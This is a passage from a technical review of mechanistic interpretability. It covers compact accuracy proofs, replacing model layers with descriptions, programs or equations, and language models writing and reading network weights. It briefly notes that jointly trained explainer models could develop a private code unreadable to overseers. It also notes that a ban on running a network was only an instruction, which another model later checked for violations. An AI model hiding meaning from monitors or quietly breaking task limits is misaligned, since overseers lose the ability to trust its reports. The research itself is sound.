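Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks have a single attention head and no ReLU layer, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. The head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the largest number is 31 and the other three are 30, for example, 31 gets just over half the total weight.

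There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Because the attention head takes a weighted average, Gross and colleagues can prove that it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers. For example, if a network is right on (50, 7, 7, 20), (50, 12, 12, 20) and the other simple inputs made from the same numbers with 50 as the maximum and 20 in last place, it must also be right on (50, 7, 12, 20). They call the proof cubic because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

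Cheaper proofs have to consider parts of the network separately and assume the worst about each. Suppose one part contributes 3 points to the right answer's lead in case A and 0 in case B, while another contributes 0 in case A and 3 in case B. The lead is always 3, but adding the two minimums gives 0. If the researcher knows that the second part depends almost entirely on the case, its average for each case can move into the first calculation, which restores the 3. Using this trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy at about the same cost:

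| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Cheaper than cubic, with the averaging trick | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Cheaper than cubic, without it | 2²¹, about 2 million | 34.9% |

Gross and colleagues compare their method to an ablation that sets every unexplained part to its most harmful value instead of to zero or its average value. The bound falls if the explanation leaves out something that could matter. Among the proofs that needed less computation, they found tighter bounds for networks whose attention depended more purely on the size of each number. A measure of explanation quality should show this pattern, although in the clearest case this property accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the bounds.

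### From a rebuild to a guarantee

The proof for the permutation networks includes a rebuild. Wu and colleagues' program labels each neuron with its representation and vectors, then builds an idealized network that follows their formula exactly. The vectors come from the trained weights, so this is not a clean-room rebuild. In the idealized network, every a and b give the same set of leads, so one run is enough to find the smallest lead.

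The program then uses the differences in weights to calculate how far the original network's scores could be from the rebuild's. In the example with values from 4 to −4, the smallest lead is 2. If the program can show that every score for some pair a and b differs by less than 1 between the two networks, the original must also get that pair right. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of pairs that pass this test.

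Wu and colleagues tried the method on 100 networks trained on S5. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them and nothing for about half, and the average guarantee was 50.4%. It took an average of 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds to run every pair. The time saved should increase for larger groups, because the computation needed for the proof grows with the square of the number of elements rather than the cube.

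Many of the failures had identifiable causes. In some networks, the neurons did not all use the same five values, and in others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. For the 55 networks with neither problem, the guarantee averaged 91.7%. All 100 networks, including those where the new formula failed, had the properties the two earlier teams had reported, so a correct description of every neuron was not enough to explain the layer.

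A similar program based on cosets could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. Its idealized networks scored the right answers higher than the wrong ones, but the possible difference from the original network was larger than that margin. The accuracy of a rebuild guarantees nothing about the original without a tight enough limit on the difference between the two networks. Some of Swaroop's rebuilds of modular-addition networks, for example, were far more accurate than the originals.

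The 0% bound is not strong evidence against the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues wrote the program themselves and acknowledge that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. Someone who favoured the coset explanation might have found a better proof. A high bound is much more informative, because it requires the original weights to be close to those in the explanation. But it guarantees only the network's accuracy, and another explanation might give an equally good bound.

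### The cost of unexplained noise

Compact proofs become harder when small errors have no known pattern. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs usually add up to about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless it can rule out the worst case. In the networks that find a maximum, the attention scores depend almost entirely on the size of each number, so a simple approximation has a small error. When Gross and colleagues approximated the matrices that produce these scores separately, the worst-case error became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound was useless.

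They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers. If so, a network could be well understood in practice and still have no compact proof. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, which would be easier to obtain but wouldn't be proofs. They also couldn't find a way to greatly reduce the computation needed to check the part of the network that copies numbers.

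Later work has done more to strengthen the explanation for permutation networks than to extend the proofs. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) constructs weights for multiplying longer sequences in any finite group, using polynomials instead of ReLU. It notes that its matrices have essentially the simple form that Wu and colleagues found in trained networks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) addresses why training leads to irreducible representations.

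*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) explores compact proofs based on crosscoders, a type of trained dictionary of features, so that researchers would not have to work out every explanation by hand. It leaves part of the attention mechanism for future work. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove a narrower guarantee: statements about a transformer's attention, such as which items receive the most weight, that hold for all sufficiently small changes to a given input. This avoids covering every possible input, but it does not bound the network's overall accuracy.

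## Replacing a layer of a language model with written descriptions

A layer of a language model does many unrelated things, so researchers have no single formula to replace it with. They usually explain it with a long list of written descriptions, one per feature. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested such a list by replacing part of one layer in Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 32,768 descriptions and a second language model that read them.

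### From activations to sentences and back

The layer is the model's sixth feedforward layer. Most of its neurons respond to several unrelated things, so Paulo and Belrose first trained a transcoder, a wider layer that imitates the original but uses only a few of its units at a time:

output = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

Here x is the layer's input. TopK keeps the 32 largest of the 32,768 values and sets the others to zero. Each active unit adds its column of W₂ to the output, scaled by its activation. The term W_skip x is a linear shortcut that bypasses the units, and including it made the imitation more accurate.

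Next, for each unit, a language model read passages in which the unit was active and wrote one sentence about what they had in common.

Llama 3 8B then acted as the simulator. Given a passage and a description, it rated from 0 to 9 how well the passage's last token (a word or piece of a word) fitted the description. Paulo and Belrose used the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gave each, as the prediction. For example, a 90% probability of 0 and a 10% probability of 5 would give a prediction of 0.5. They rescaled the predictions for all the units, applied TopK, and used W₂ to turn the result into an output for the rest of Pythia.

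The descriptions therefore replace only W₁ and b₁, which determine when each unit fires. Each unit's effect and the shortcut still come from learned weights. Even a perfect score would support the descriptions only as accounts of when the units fire.

### The loss after each stage

Pythia's original loss on the test passages was 3.19 per token. Paulo and Belrose compared each modified model with copies of Pythia saved earlier in training:

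| Sixth feedforward layer | Share of training data seen by a Pythia copy with similar loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 100% |
| Transcoder | 25% |
| Simulated activations, calibrated | 10–15% |
| Output set to zero | Similar to the row above |
| Simulated activations, uncalibrated | Almost none |

The percentages are approximate because Pythia's loss on these passages did not fall steadily during training. It is still clear enough that the rewritten layer worked about as well as no layer at all, so its share of loss recovered is close to zero. When Paulo and Belrose replaced only some of the units, replacing randomly chosen units did more damage than zeroing them. They got similar results when they rewrote a sparse autoencoder at the same depth.

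The baseline is slightly ambiguous because Paulo and Belrose describe it both as setting the layer's output to zero and as predicting that every unit is inactive. With every unit inactive, the shortcut and b₂ would still contribute to the output. If the baseline removed these too, the comparison overstates how much the descriptions contribute, because the rewritten layer kept the shortcut and b₂, which are useful without the descriptions.

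### Why false positives do so much damage

Only about one unit in a thousand is active on any token. The simulator's specificity, meaning the share of inactive units that it correctly marks as inactive, averaged around 80%. That would be respectable for a common feature, but it is disastrous here. The table assumes that the simulator also detects all 32 active units:

| Specificity | False positives per token | Share of flagged units that are active |
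|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |

TopK keeps the 32 flagged units with the highest predictions and discards the rest. This helps only if the truly active units rank highest. Otherwise, it discards some of them and keeps false positives instead.

A wrong unit also does more harm than a missing one, because it adds something to the output that should not be there. Suppose 32 units are active and each contributes a vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. Predicting nothing gives a squared error of 32. A prediction of 32 units with m correct misses 32 − m units and adds 32 − m wrong ones, for an error of 64 − 2m. This is better than predicting nothing only if more than half the units are correct. A simulator that found ten of the 32 would do far better than chance, which finds 0.03 on average, but its error would be 44. Real units don't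 fit these assumptions exactly, but the example helps explain why zero is a hard baseline to beat.

Paulo and Belrose removed many of the false positives with quantile normalization. For each unit, they ranked the simulator's predictions and replaced each one with the true activation at the same rank. If a unit is active on one token in a thousand, only the top thousandth of its predictions stay above zero. This also removed many correct detections, but the loss improved from that of a barely trained model to the 10–15% level.

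The calibration depends on how often and how strongly each unit fires, which the descriptions don't include. The calibration is also hard to estimate for rare events. Paulo and Belrose made their predictions on 10,000 passages, in which an average unit is active about ten times. With 1,000 passages, an average unit would be active about once, and the loss was much worse.

When Paulo and Belrose instead matched the predictions to the true distribution on the test passages, the rewritten layer did beat the zero baseline, but the comparison was unfair because the calibration used the test data. They expect that 100,000 passages would give a similar improvement without using the test data, but even 10,000 had required 327 million predictions.

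### The transcoder, the descriptions and the simulator

The transcoder alone causes the fall from 100% to 25%, since that version uses no descriptions. The further fall to 10–15% comes from the descriptions and the simulator together.

Paulo and Belrose mainly blame the descriptions for being too vague. This is plausible, because the model that wrote them worked from passages in which the unit was active and had little reason to mention similar passages in which it was inactive. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) gives an example of the kind of exception a description can miss. A feature might promote "English" after "speaks" when the text mentions a Canadian city, but not when that city is Montreal. In GPT-2 small, over a quarter of the features studied in the first layer had exceptions of this kind. Describing a typical feature well took around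 100 simpler rules, which would be hard to fit into one sentence.

However, the 80% specificity measures the descriptions and the simulator together. Calibration greatly improved the loss without changing the descriptions, so the simulator's poor use of the rating scale must have caused much of the damage. One could separate the effects of the descriptions and the simulator by giving the same descriptions to a stronger simulator. One could also invent units with exact rules, such as "the token is a comma", so that any mistakes would come from the simulator.

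Training the reader can produce much better reconstructions, but it makes them weaker evidence about the text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The rebuilt vectors explained 60–80% of the variance. Because the two copies were trained together, they could develop a private code. The researchers note that their training objective does not require the text to be readable or related to the activation's content. They kept the text readable by starting with ordinary summaries and penalizing drift, but it still contained false claims about the input.

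*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system, built by Chalnev, whose descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the reconstruction loop worked, not that the descriptions were good. In the Pythia experiment, Llama was not trained in such a loop and could use only the ordinary meaning of the sentences, so its poor score is more informative about the sentences themselves.

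Editing the description is a better test of a trained pair. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations partway through a rhyming couplet and replaced its references to a rabbit with references to a mouse. They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. At sufficient strength, this changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

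### Python programs for attention heads

Programs have been more successful than sentences, at least for attention. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used a language model to write a Python function for each of the 1,664 attention heads in four models. For each head, the language model received a summary of where the head attended in some example sentences. It wrote a function that takes a sentence and returns a table of attention weights, then revised the function once based on the function's best and worst predictions. Producing all the functions cost about $150.

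The researchers scored each program by dividing its overlap with the real table by the combined area of the two. If a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program gives all the weight to the first, the overlap is 0.7, the combined area is 1.3 and the score is 0.54.

They then chose the best program for each head from the whole library. In GPT-2, the best program had been written for a different head 95.8% of the time, and choosing from the whole library raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.61. In TinyLlama, the best program came from a different head 99.9% of the time, and the average rose from 0.28 to 0.67. (The main text gives higher averages for the chosen programs, 0.69 and 0.74, without explaining the difference.) The language model was therefore fairly poor at explaining the particular head it was given, and much of the success came from searching a large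 collection of programs, many of them simple.

Hayes and colleagues tested the programs by putting the programs' attention tables into the running models, starting with the best-fitting heads. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose by about 0.15. They ran this test on the same collection of simple stories they had used to write the programs.

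Hayes and colleagues compared the programs with two baselines. Giving heads programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by over 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads. Setting the heads' contributions to zero did much less harm, but was still worse than using the chosen programs at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B. In TinyLlama, the programs and zeroing had indistinguishable effects until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or zeroed. They suspect that many of the earliest heads are attention sinks, which attend mainly to the first token and contribute little.

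The results on six question-answering benchmarks provide little evidence that the programs captured what the replaced heads do. Models kept most of their accuracy with 30–40% of their heads replaced, and the researchers conclude that their method "can almost completely capture the functional role" of these heads. But deleting the same heads gave nearly the same accuracy until about half were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. The perplexity results are better evidence because the programs beat deletion on that measure in two of the three models.

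A stricter baseline would give each head its average attention pattern, whatever the input. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, did this to 25% of the heads in a model with 124 million parameters, and perplexity rose by only 0.77%. With the same share of heads, randomly drawn preferences for certain positions did almost as well. Their figure is not directly comparable with the 16%, because they made the change halfway through training and the rest of the model could adapt. The result still shows that a model can do well with a quarter of its attention patterns fixed, without anyone explaining what the heads were doing.

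The programs also explain only where each head attends, because the original weights still determine what information it copies from there and how that information affects later layers.

### Equations for feedforward layers

In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) replaced feedforward layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B with equations. They compressed each layer's input to 32 numbers and its output to eight, then used an evolutionary search to find eight formulas connecting them. Replacing the least sensitive layer raised perplexity by 0.444, and replacing four layers raised it by at most about 3 points.

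The equations did better than skipping the layers and at least as well as a control that kept the original layers but compressed their inputs and outputs in the same way. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the compression. But the equations' variables are statistical combinations of activations with no stated meaning, so a short formula does not by itself explain what the layer does with language.

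A close fit to a layer's activations can be misleading, so it was important to test the equations inside the model. In a Llama model studied in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026), a linear formula explained 96% of the variance for the first feedforward layer and 98% for the fourth. Putting these formulas into the model raised perplexity by 76 and 40 points, respectively. Early layers were especially sensitive because small errors there affected all the later layers.

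### Splitting the weights instead

Another approach starts with an exact copy of the network and simplifies it. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues did this for small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026). They rewrote each network in RASP, a family of programming languages designed around transformer operations, and used interventions to find a small part of the program that was sufficient on its own. When a network worked on inputs longer than those it was trained on, this method often produced a simple program.

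Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and elsewhere have tried to split up the weights of a language model. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divided 24 weight matrices in a four-layer model into 38,912 simple pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use. Each piece is a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. For each matrix W, they also kept a remainder Δ:

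W = piece 1 + piece 2 + … + Δ

Δ is whatever remains after subtracting the pieces from the original matrix, so the pieces and Δ always add up to that matrix. With all of them switched on, the network is therefore the original network, however badly the researchers chose or labelled the pieces. For example, the matrix with rows (2 1) and (1 2) is the sum of a piece with rows (2 1) and (0 0) and a piece with rows (0 0) and (1 2). It is also the sum of a piece with rows (1.5 1.5) and (1.5 1.5) and a piece with rows (0.5 −0.5) and (−0.5 0.5). Both sums are exact, so we can't use exactness to determine which pieces the network really uses.

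The informative test is to switch pieces off. A separate trained network predicts how important each piece is for each token, and the method tries to find pieces that can be switched off, fully or partly and in any combination, when they are unimportant. On average, about 205 pieces mattered for a token. The results below leave out Δ:

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Share of training computation needed for the same loss |
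|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important pieces, with others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Braun and colleagues also searched for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces to switch off. A short search did fairly little damage, but after 160 steps the output had little in common with the original. They argue that complete robustness to such a search is not necessarily desirable, and that good reconstruction is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful decomposition.

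None of these figures depends on the labels, so swapping the labels "coordinating conjunctions" and "newlines" would leave every loss in the table unchanged. The researchers tested the pieces' meaning separately by giving a language model several passages, all but one of which used a given piece, and asking it to find the exception. This tests whether the passages have something in common but not whether the label describes it correctly. Their automatic labels did not mention that two pieces respond mainly to tokens near the start of a text. Their edit to the weights involved in predicting emoticons comes closer to testing an explanation, because they chose the edit using their understanding of the pieces.

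The method from the Pythia experiment could test the labels too. A simulator would use each label and the text to decide which pieces to leave on. Unlike in that experiment, switching off an important piece would be the worse mistake because it could change the answer, while leaving an unimportant one on should do little harm. The test would also have to limit how many pieces the simulator can use, because leaving every piece on would almost exactly reproduce the original network without using the labels.

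## Networks written by language models and translated back into code

When the written descriptions of Pythia's layer failed, nobody had correct ones to compare them with. A researcher can avoid this problem by starting from the explanation, written as a program, then turning it into weights and checking whether someone else can recover the program from the weights alone. Until recently, turning a program into weights required a compiler or a person working by hand, as with Olah's curve-detector program. In 2026, language models began to do it for small networks.

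### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. One program in the paper computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of the letters so far that are "x". It first marks each letter with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks up to the current position. For the text "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the fractions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

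Tracr lists the program's operations and the values that each one can produce. It then uses a hand-engineered library to build a block of weights for each operation. An operation that works on one position at a time becomes a feedforward layer, and an operation that moves information between positions becomes an attention head. Tracr puts the blocks in a workable order and gives each variable its own dimensions in the running total that the layers share. In the network for counting "x", this total has 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fraction.

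Sorting a list of numbers with no repeats takes only slightly more. One attention head and one feedforward layer count how many numbers are smaller than each number, which gives that number's place in the sorted list. A second attention head then moves each number to its place.

Compiled networks are unusual test cases for interpretability tools, though. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that, unlike in trained networks, most of the weights and activations are zero and no two features share a dimension. A tool could do well on compiled networks and badly on other networks.

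Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new networks to follow the compiled ones. During training, they took a part's activation on one input and inserted it while the network was processing another. They did the same to the matching part of the compiled network and trained the new network to give the same output. They also penalized any change in output when they swapped the activations of a part that was supposed to have no role. The resulting weights look much more like ordinary trained weights, and accuracy also changed more like it does in ordinary networks when an automatic tool removed parts.

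The drawback of this realism is that Gupta and colleagues don't know how the weights compute each variable, which they would know in a compiled network. They know only which part computes it, because the parts they matched are whole attention heads and feedforward layers.

*TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) asked GPT-4-turbo to write 101 RASP programs, giving it 20 examples and five attempts at each program. It got 57 right, and people had to write the rest.

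### Weights in a single reply

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, could write a network's weights without a compiler. They called this weight-space programming. Astra received the rules and source code of a simple version of the game Breakout and wrote a complete network in one reply. It could not run code, or train or test the network. The network scored 517 points on average.

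In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute in a three-day sprint that began the day after the post appeared. Astra's three networks scored 514, 550 and 307. The ability is clearly real, though the third network was much weaker than the others.

The game takes place on a 10 × 10 grid, with six channels for different kinds of objects, so the network has 600 inputs, each 0 or 1. It has two hidden layers of 32 units and six outputs, one for each action. Including biases, that makes 19,232 + 1,056 + 198 = 20,486 numbers to write.

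Astra might have memorized a Breakout network from its training data. To rule this out, Goworek and colleagues invented two variants of the game, one mirrored and one upside down, and asked Astra to write a network for each. Its network for the standard game scored almost nothing on the variants (0.5 and 0.0), but the networks it wrote for them averaged 515 points on each, which memory of an existing network cannot explain.

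The comparison with training is much less reliable. Takehi and colleagues compare Astra's 517 points with 25 for a network of the same shape trained for 500 million steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method for learning a game by trial and error. Goworek and colleagues suspect that this baseline was poorly tuned. They cite a 2024 paper in which a tuned version of PPO reached 679 on the same game, although its setup and scoring may differ. They could not check the baseline because its networks were not public, and they did not retrain them. The result therefore shows that Astra can write a good Breakout network, but not that writing a network works better than training one.

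They also asked each language model to write its strategy as a Python program, to separate its ability to play from its ability to put the strategy into weights.

| Model | Released | Breakout score, Python program | Breakout score, network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 580 | 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 79 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 626 | 112 |
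| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 696 | 457 |

Each program score comes from a single program, so the differences between programs may be partly luck. Claude Opus 5.5's figure of 112 counts two of its three attempts as zero because it ran out of space before writing any weights, while its one finished network scored 336. Still, Claude Opus 5 could write an excellent program in July but only a poor network. The new ability in September was translating the strategy into weights, though the translation still loses some performance, since every model's program scored higher than its networks.

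### From the ball to the paddle

In the Breakout network from the MIT post, only 815 of the 20,486 numbers are not zero, and only six of the 32 units in the first layer do anything. According to Goworek and colleagues, two of these units track which way the ball is moving. The other four predict the column where it will land, accounting for any bounces off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. The network has no connections from the bricks, so it returns the ball and lets it hit whatever is there.

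A simplified design, invented for illustration, shows how a few units can do this. Only one cell on the grid contains the ball, so a unit's weight for that cell can hold any number the author likes, including a landing column worked out in advance. Let R be the landing column if the ball is moving right, L the landing column if it is moving left, and p the paddle's column. A second channel shows the ball's previous position, so subtracting the old column from the new one gives the direction d, which is 1 for right and −1 for left. Four units are then enough:

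- ReLU(R − p + 100(d − 1))
- ReLU(p − R + 100(d − 1))
- ReLU(L − p − 100(d + 1))
- ReLU(p − L − 100(d + 1))

When the ball moves right, the terms with 100 are zero in the first two units and −200 in the last two, which switches the last two off. When it moves left, the reverse happens. The first and third units push the output toward moving the paddle right, and the second and fourth push it toward moving the paddle left.

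Suppose the columns run from 0 to 9, the paddle is in column 3, and the ball is in column 7, five rows above the paddle. If the ball is moving right, it passes through columns 8, 9, 8, 7 and 6, so R is 6. The first unit then has an activation of 3, the others are zero, and the paddle moves right. If the ball is moving left, it lands in column 2, so only the fourth unit is active, with a value of 1, and the paddle moves left.

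The number 100 in this design is arbitrary, as long as it is large enough to outweigh any possible difference between two columns. Astra's network also uses large weights. Those into its second layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000, so the units there work as switches that are either fully on or fully off. In a network trained with PPO, by contrast, nearly all the weights are in use, their median size is 0.08, and the largest is below 9.

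Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the MIT experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 on different control tasks, such as balancing a pole. Each network Claude wrote for these tasks implemented a controller known from textbooks, and on four of five tasks they beat networks trained with PPO for 100,000 steps. Claude also wrote a network with 1.48 million parameters to play Go on a small board. It won at least 85% of its games against each of three trained opponents, though these were much weaker than the ones in the MIT experiment.

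### The return trip

Goworek and colleagues then gave Astra's Breakout network to two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and a separate copy of Astra, and asked each to translate it into Python. The models received the network's weights and the game's rules and source code. They could use Python to analyse the weights, but they were not allowed to run the network or any layer of it, or to simulate the game, so they had to work out the strategy from the weights. Opus took about six minutes and Astra about four.

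Both programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested. Over 1,000 games, each averaged 502.9 points, the same as the network.

When Astra wrote the network, it described what each unit should compute, and both translations matched that description: two units for direction, four for the landing column, and a second layer that moves the paddle. Researchers can therefore check the explanation itself as well as the behaviour it predicts, which matters because a program could match the network's behaviour without working the same way. A trained network has no such description to compare with, because nobody designed it.

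The check is imperfect because Astra's full reasoning is hidden, so the description includes only what it reported. One of the two translators was also the model that wrote the network and might favour the same designs, so Opus's translation is a useful second check. A person can also compare the description with the weights directly, since the first layer has only six active units.

A more serious worry is that the translators knew the rules of Breakout, so they could have ignored the weights and written a sensible Breakout player that happened to match the network. Two further tests make this unlikely. In the first, the same translators worked on networks written by Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 336, 14 and 1 respectively. The translators' programs again matched the networks in every game state tested, including their mistakes. Working out how to play well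 would not lead a translator to the particular mistakes of a network that scores one point. In the second test, the translators were told nothing about the game. They worked out that the inputs formed a 10 × 10 grid, and their programs still reproduced the outputs of Astra's network.

The ban on running the network was only an instruction, and nothing physically prevented a violation. Another language model later checked the records and found none. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) enforces such limits in 42 tasks on reading, repairing and writing networks. Its software traces the arithmetic that a language model does on the weights. If it detects a sequence of operations that amounts to running the network, it gives the attempt a score of zero until a person has reviewed it. Repeating the Breakout translation under those conditions would show whether it can be done without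 running the network.

The size of the weights affects how exact a translation can be. Astra's programs match its network even on boards that cannot occur in a game, such as one with several balls, because the network's second-layer units are always fully on or off. Claude Opus 5.5 used weights of 3 and −3 in the corresponding places. Its units can be partly on, so simple rules describe its network exactly only for boards that can occur.

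Writing such a network also seems harder than reading it. GPT-5.6 Sol's own Breakout networks averaged 31 points, but it translated Astra's network into code with no errors in the states tested.

### A task without a program

Breakout suits this method because a few exact rules are enough to play it well. By contrast, people easily recognize handwritten digits but cannot write down rules that cover all the ways of drawing a 9.

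Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 32 units, again in one reply and without access to any images.

| Method | Accuracy on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|
| Weights written by Astra, average of three networks | 49.6% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Training on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

Astra's networks all had the same design. The first layer detected ink in certain regions, strokes, bars and the insides of loops, and the second compared the results with several imagined versions of each digit. The networks recognized 74–86% of 0s and 1s but only 17–23% of 9s.

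Guessing would score about 10%, so Astra did turn a general idea of what digits look like into useful weights. It also wrote networks for digits rotated by a quarter turn, which did just as well, again suggesting that it was not recalling an existing network. The comparison with the other two methods is somewhat unfair, because both used 60,000 images and Astra used none, but the test is meant to examine that difference. The weights that distinguish a carelessly written 4 from a 9 have to come from examples, which an author working only from an explanation doesn't have.

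The results in *WeightBench* show a similar divide. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two best models scored 0.83 and 0.86 for writing networks from scratch, mostly to play games, but 0.40 and 0.57 for repairing faulty networks. When the faulty network was a language model, no model's repair came close to one fitted by training. Every model scored below 0.24 for compressing networks without data. These scores come from only one or two attempts per task. The true figures may be higher, because Marasini and colleagues count unreviewed attempts as failures.

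Repairs can also succeed for different reasons. In the MIT experiment, Astra raised the score of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. The model tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space, and Astra traced this to one direction in the activations and removed it from two layers. When Kundu gave Claude the same model, the score rose from 6.7% to between 51% and 58%. Claude rescaled the final outputs, which makes word choice more random, and changed the scores of a few words linked to the looping, but it did not change the internal direction. The rescaling alone accounted for about a third of the gain. Because different repairs produced similar gains, neither result is much evidence for an account of what caused the loops.

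### Reading networks that nobody designed

Language models do worse on trained networks. In the MIT experiment, Astra named the game that each of four trained networks played. Goworek and colleagues got the same result in all 12 attempts, and when they shuffled the weights within each matrix, Astra's performance fell to chance, so it was using the weights. However, a person can see much of the same information, such as the row where the paddle moves, in a simple picture of the first layer with darker cells for larger weights.

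To see whether Astra could go further, the researchers trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. In one of them, the player walks to a mole and hits it with a particular action. Astra found all nine holes and named the game Whac-A-Mole in every attempt, but it wrongly said that the player collects moles by stepping on them. It worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed what the actions did.

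Kundu found that Claude recognized all ten of his untrained networks as untrained, but often defaulted to likely answers when asked about training data. It gave English as the training language in all 15 attempts, although only one of the three networks had learned from English text.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, designed a control that separates reading the weights from guessing more cleanly. He trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights as text. The vehicle classes are normally numbered 0, 1, 8 and 9, and the rest are animals. Claude identified the collection and found the split between vehicles and animals in the output weights. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to 2, 4, 5 and 7, which does not affect how the network processes images. Claude found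 the split in its new place but still named the classes in their usual order. It mistook cars, ships and trucks for four-legged animals, and its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong.

When Ahmed shuffled the weights, Claude's confidence that the network had learned from CIFAR-10 fell from 90% to 45%, but CIFAR-10 was still its best guess. Claude also mistook a nearly perfect classifier of satellite images for a classifier of animal photographs, and labelled the output for trees "frog". Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, and Claude had no tools to help it work through about 125,000 numbers. The reordering test is still persuasive, because Claude did the arithmetic correctly and got only the meanings wrong. It seems to have calculated real properties of the weights and then supplied the names from memory.

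### Ten parameters or sixty-two

Astra's solution has 815 weights, while a trained network's has thousands. AdderBoard, a public contest run by Papailiopoulos, offers some evidence on whether training could find such compact solutions. Contestants try to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 test pairs. The contest ranks networks with hand-set weights separately from networks that learned their weights with a general training method.

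The contest began when Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents to train the smallest adder they could. Their networks had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. By April 2026, the smallest trained network had 62 parameters and the smallest hand-coded one had 10, and both got every test pair right.

The rules prevent contestants from hiding the addition in ordinary code. The network must use attention and produce the answer one digit at a time, and the surrounding program must be able to run other transformers on other tasks. The weights therefore have to line up the digits, add them and carry between columns.

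One hand-coded entry, with 36 parameters, uses an attention head to read a whole number at once. Attention weights are exponentials of scores, and this network lowers the score by log 10 for each step of distance, so each digit gets ten times the weight of the next one further away. If the leading digit is closest, the digits 4, 7 and 2 receive weights in the ratio 100 : 10 : 1, and their weighted average is a fixed fraction of 472. The entry uses high-precision arithmetic, presumably because two ten-digit numbers can differ by only one part in ten billion.

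Papailiopoulos explains the gap between the two rankings by noting that hand-coded networks don't need to be discoverable by gradient descent. A person can choose a weight that works only at one exact value, whereas training has to reach that value through small improvements. This is a good reason to expect people and training to find different solutions.

The totals exaggerate the difference, though. The contest counts a number once even if the network uses it in many places, and it doesn't count fixed encodings of position. The total for a ten-parameter adder therefore leaves out much of the structure in its design. The record for trained networks also fell by 99% as contestants improved their methods and built more structure into their networks, so 62 may reflect their effort as much as the limits of training.

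You also can't tell from the number of parameters which method an adder uses. A trained adder could carry digits the same way as a hand-coded one but use more parameters. To find out, someone would have to explain a trained adder and compare the explanation with a hand-coded design, which should be feasible for an adder with 62 parameters.

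## What a matching rebuild leaves unverified

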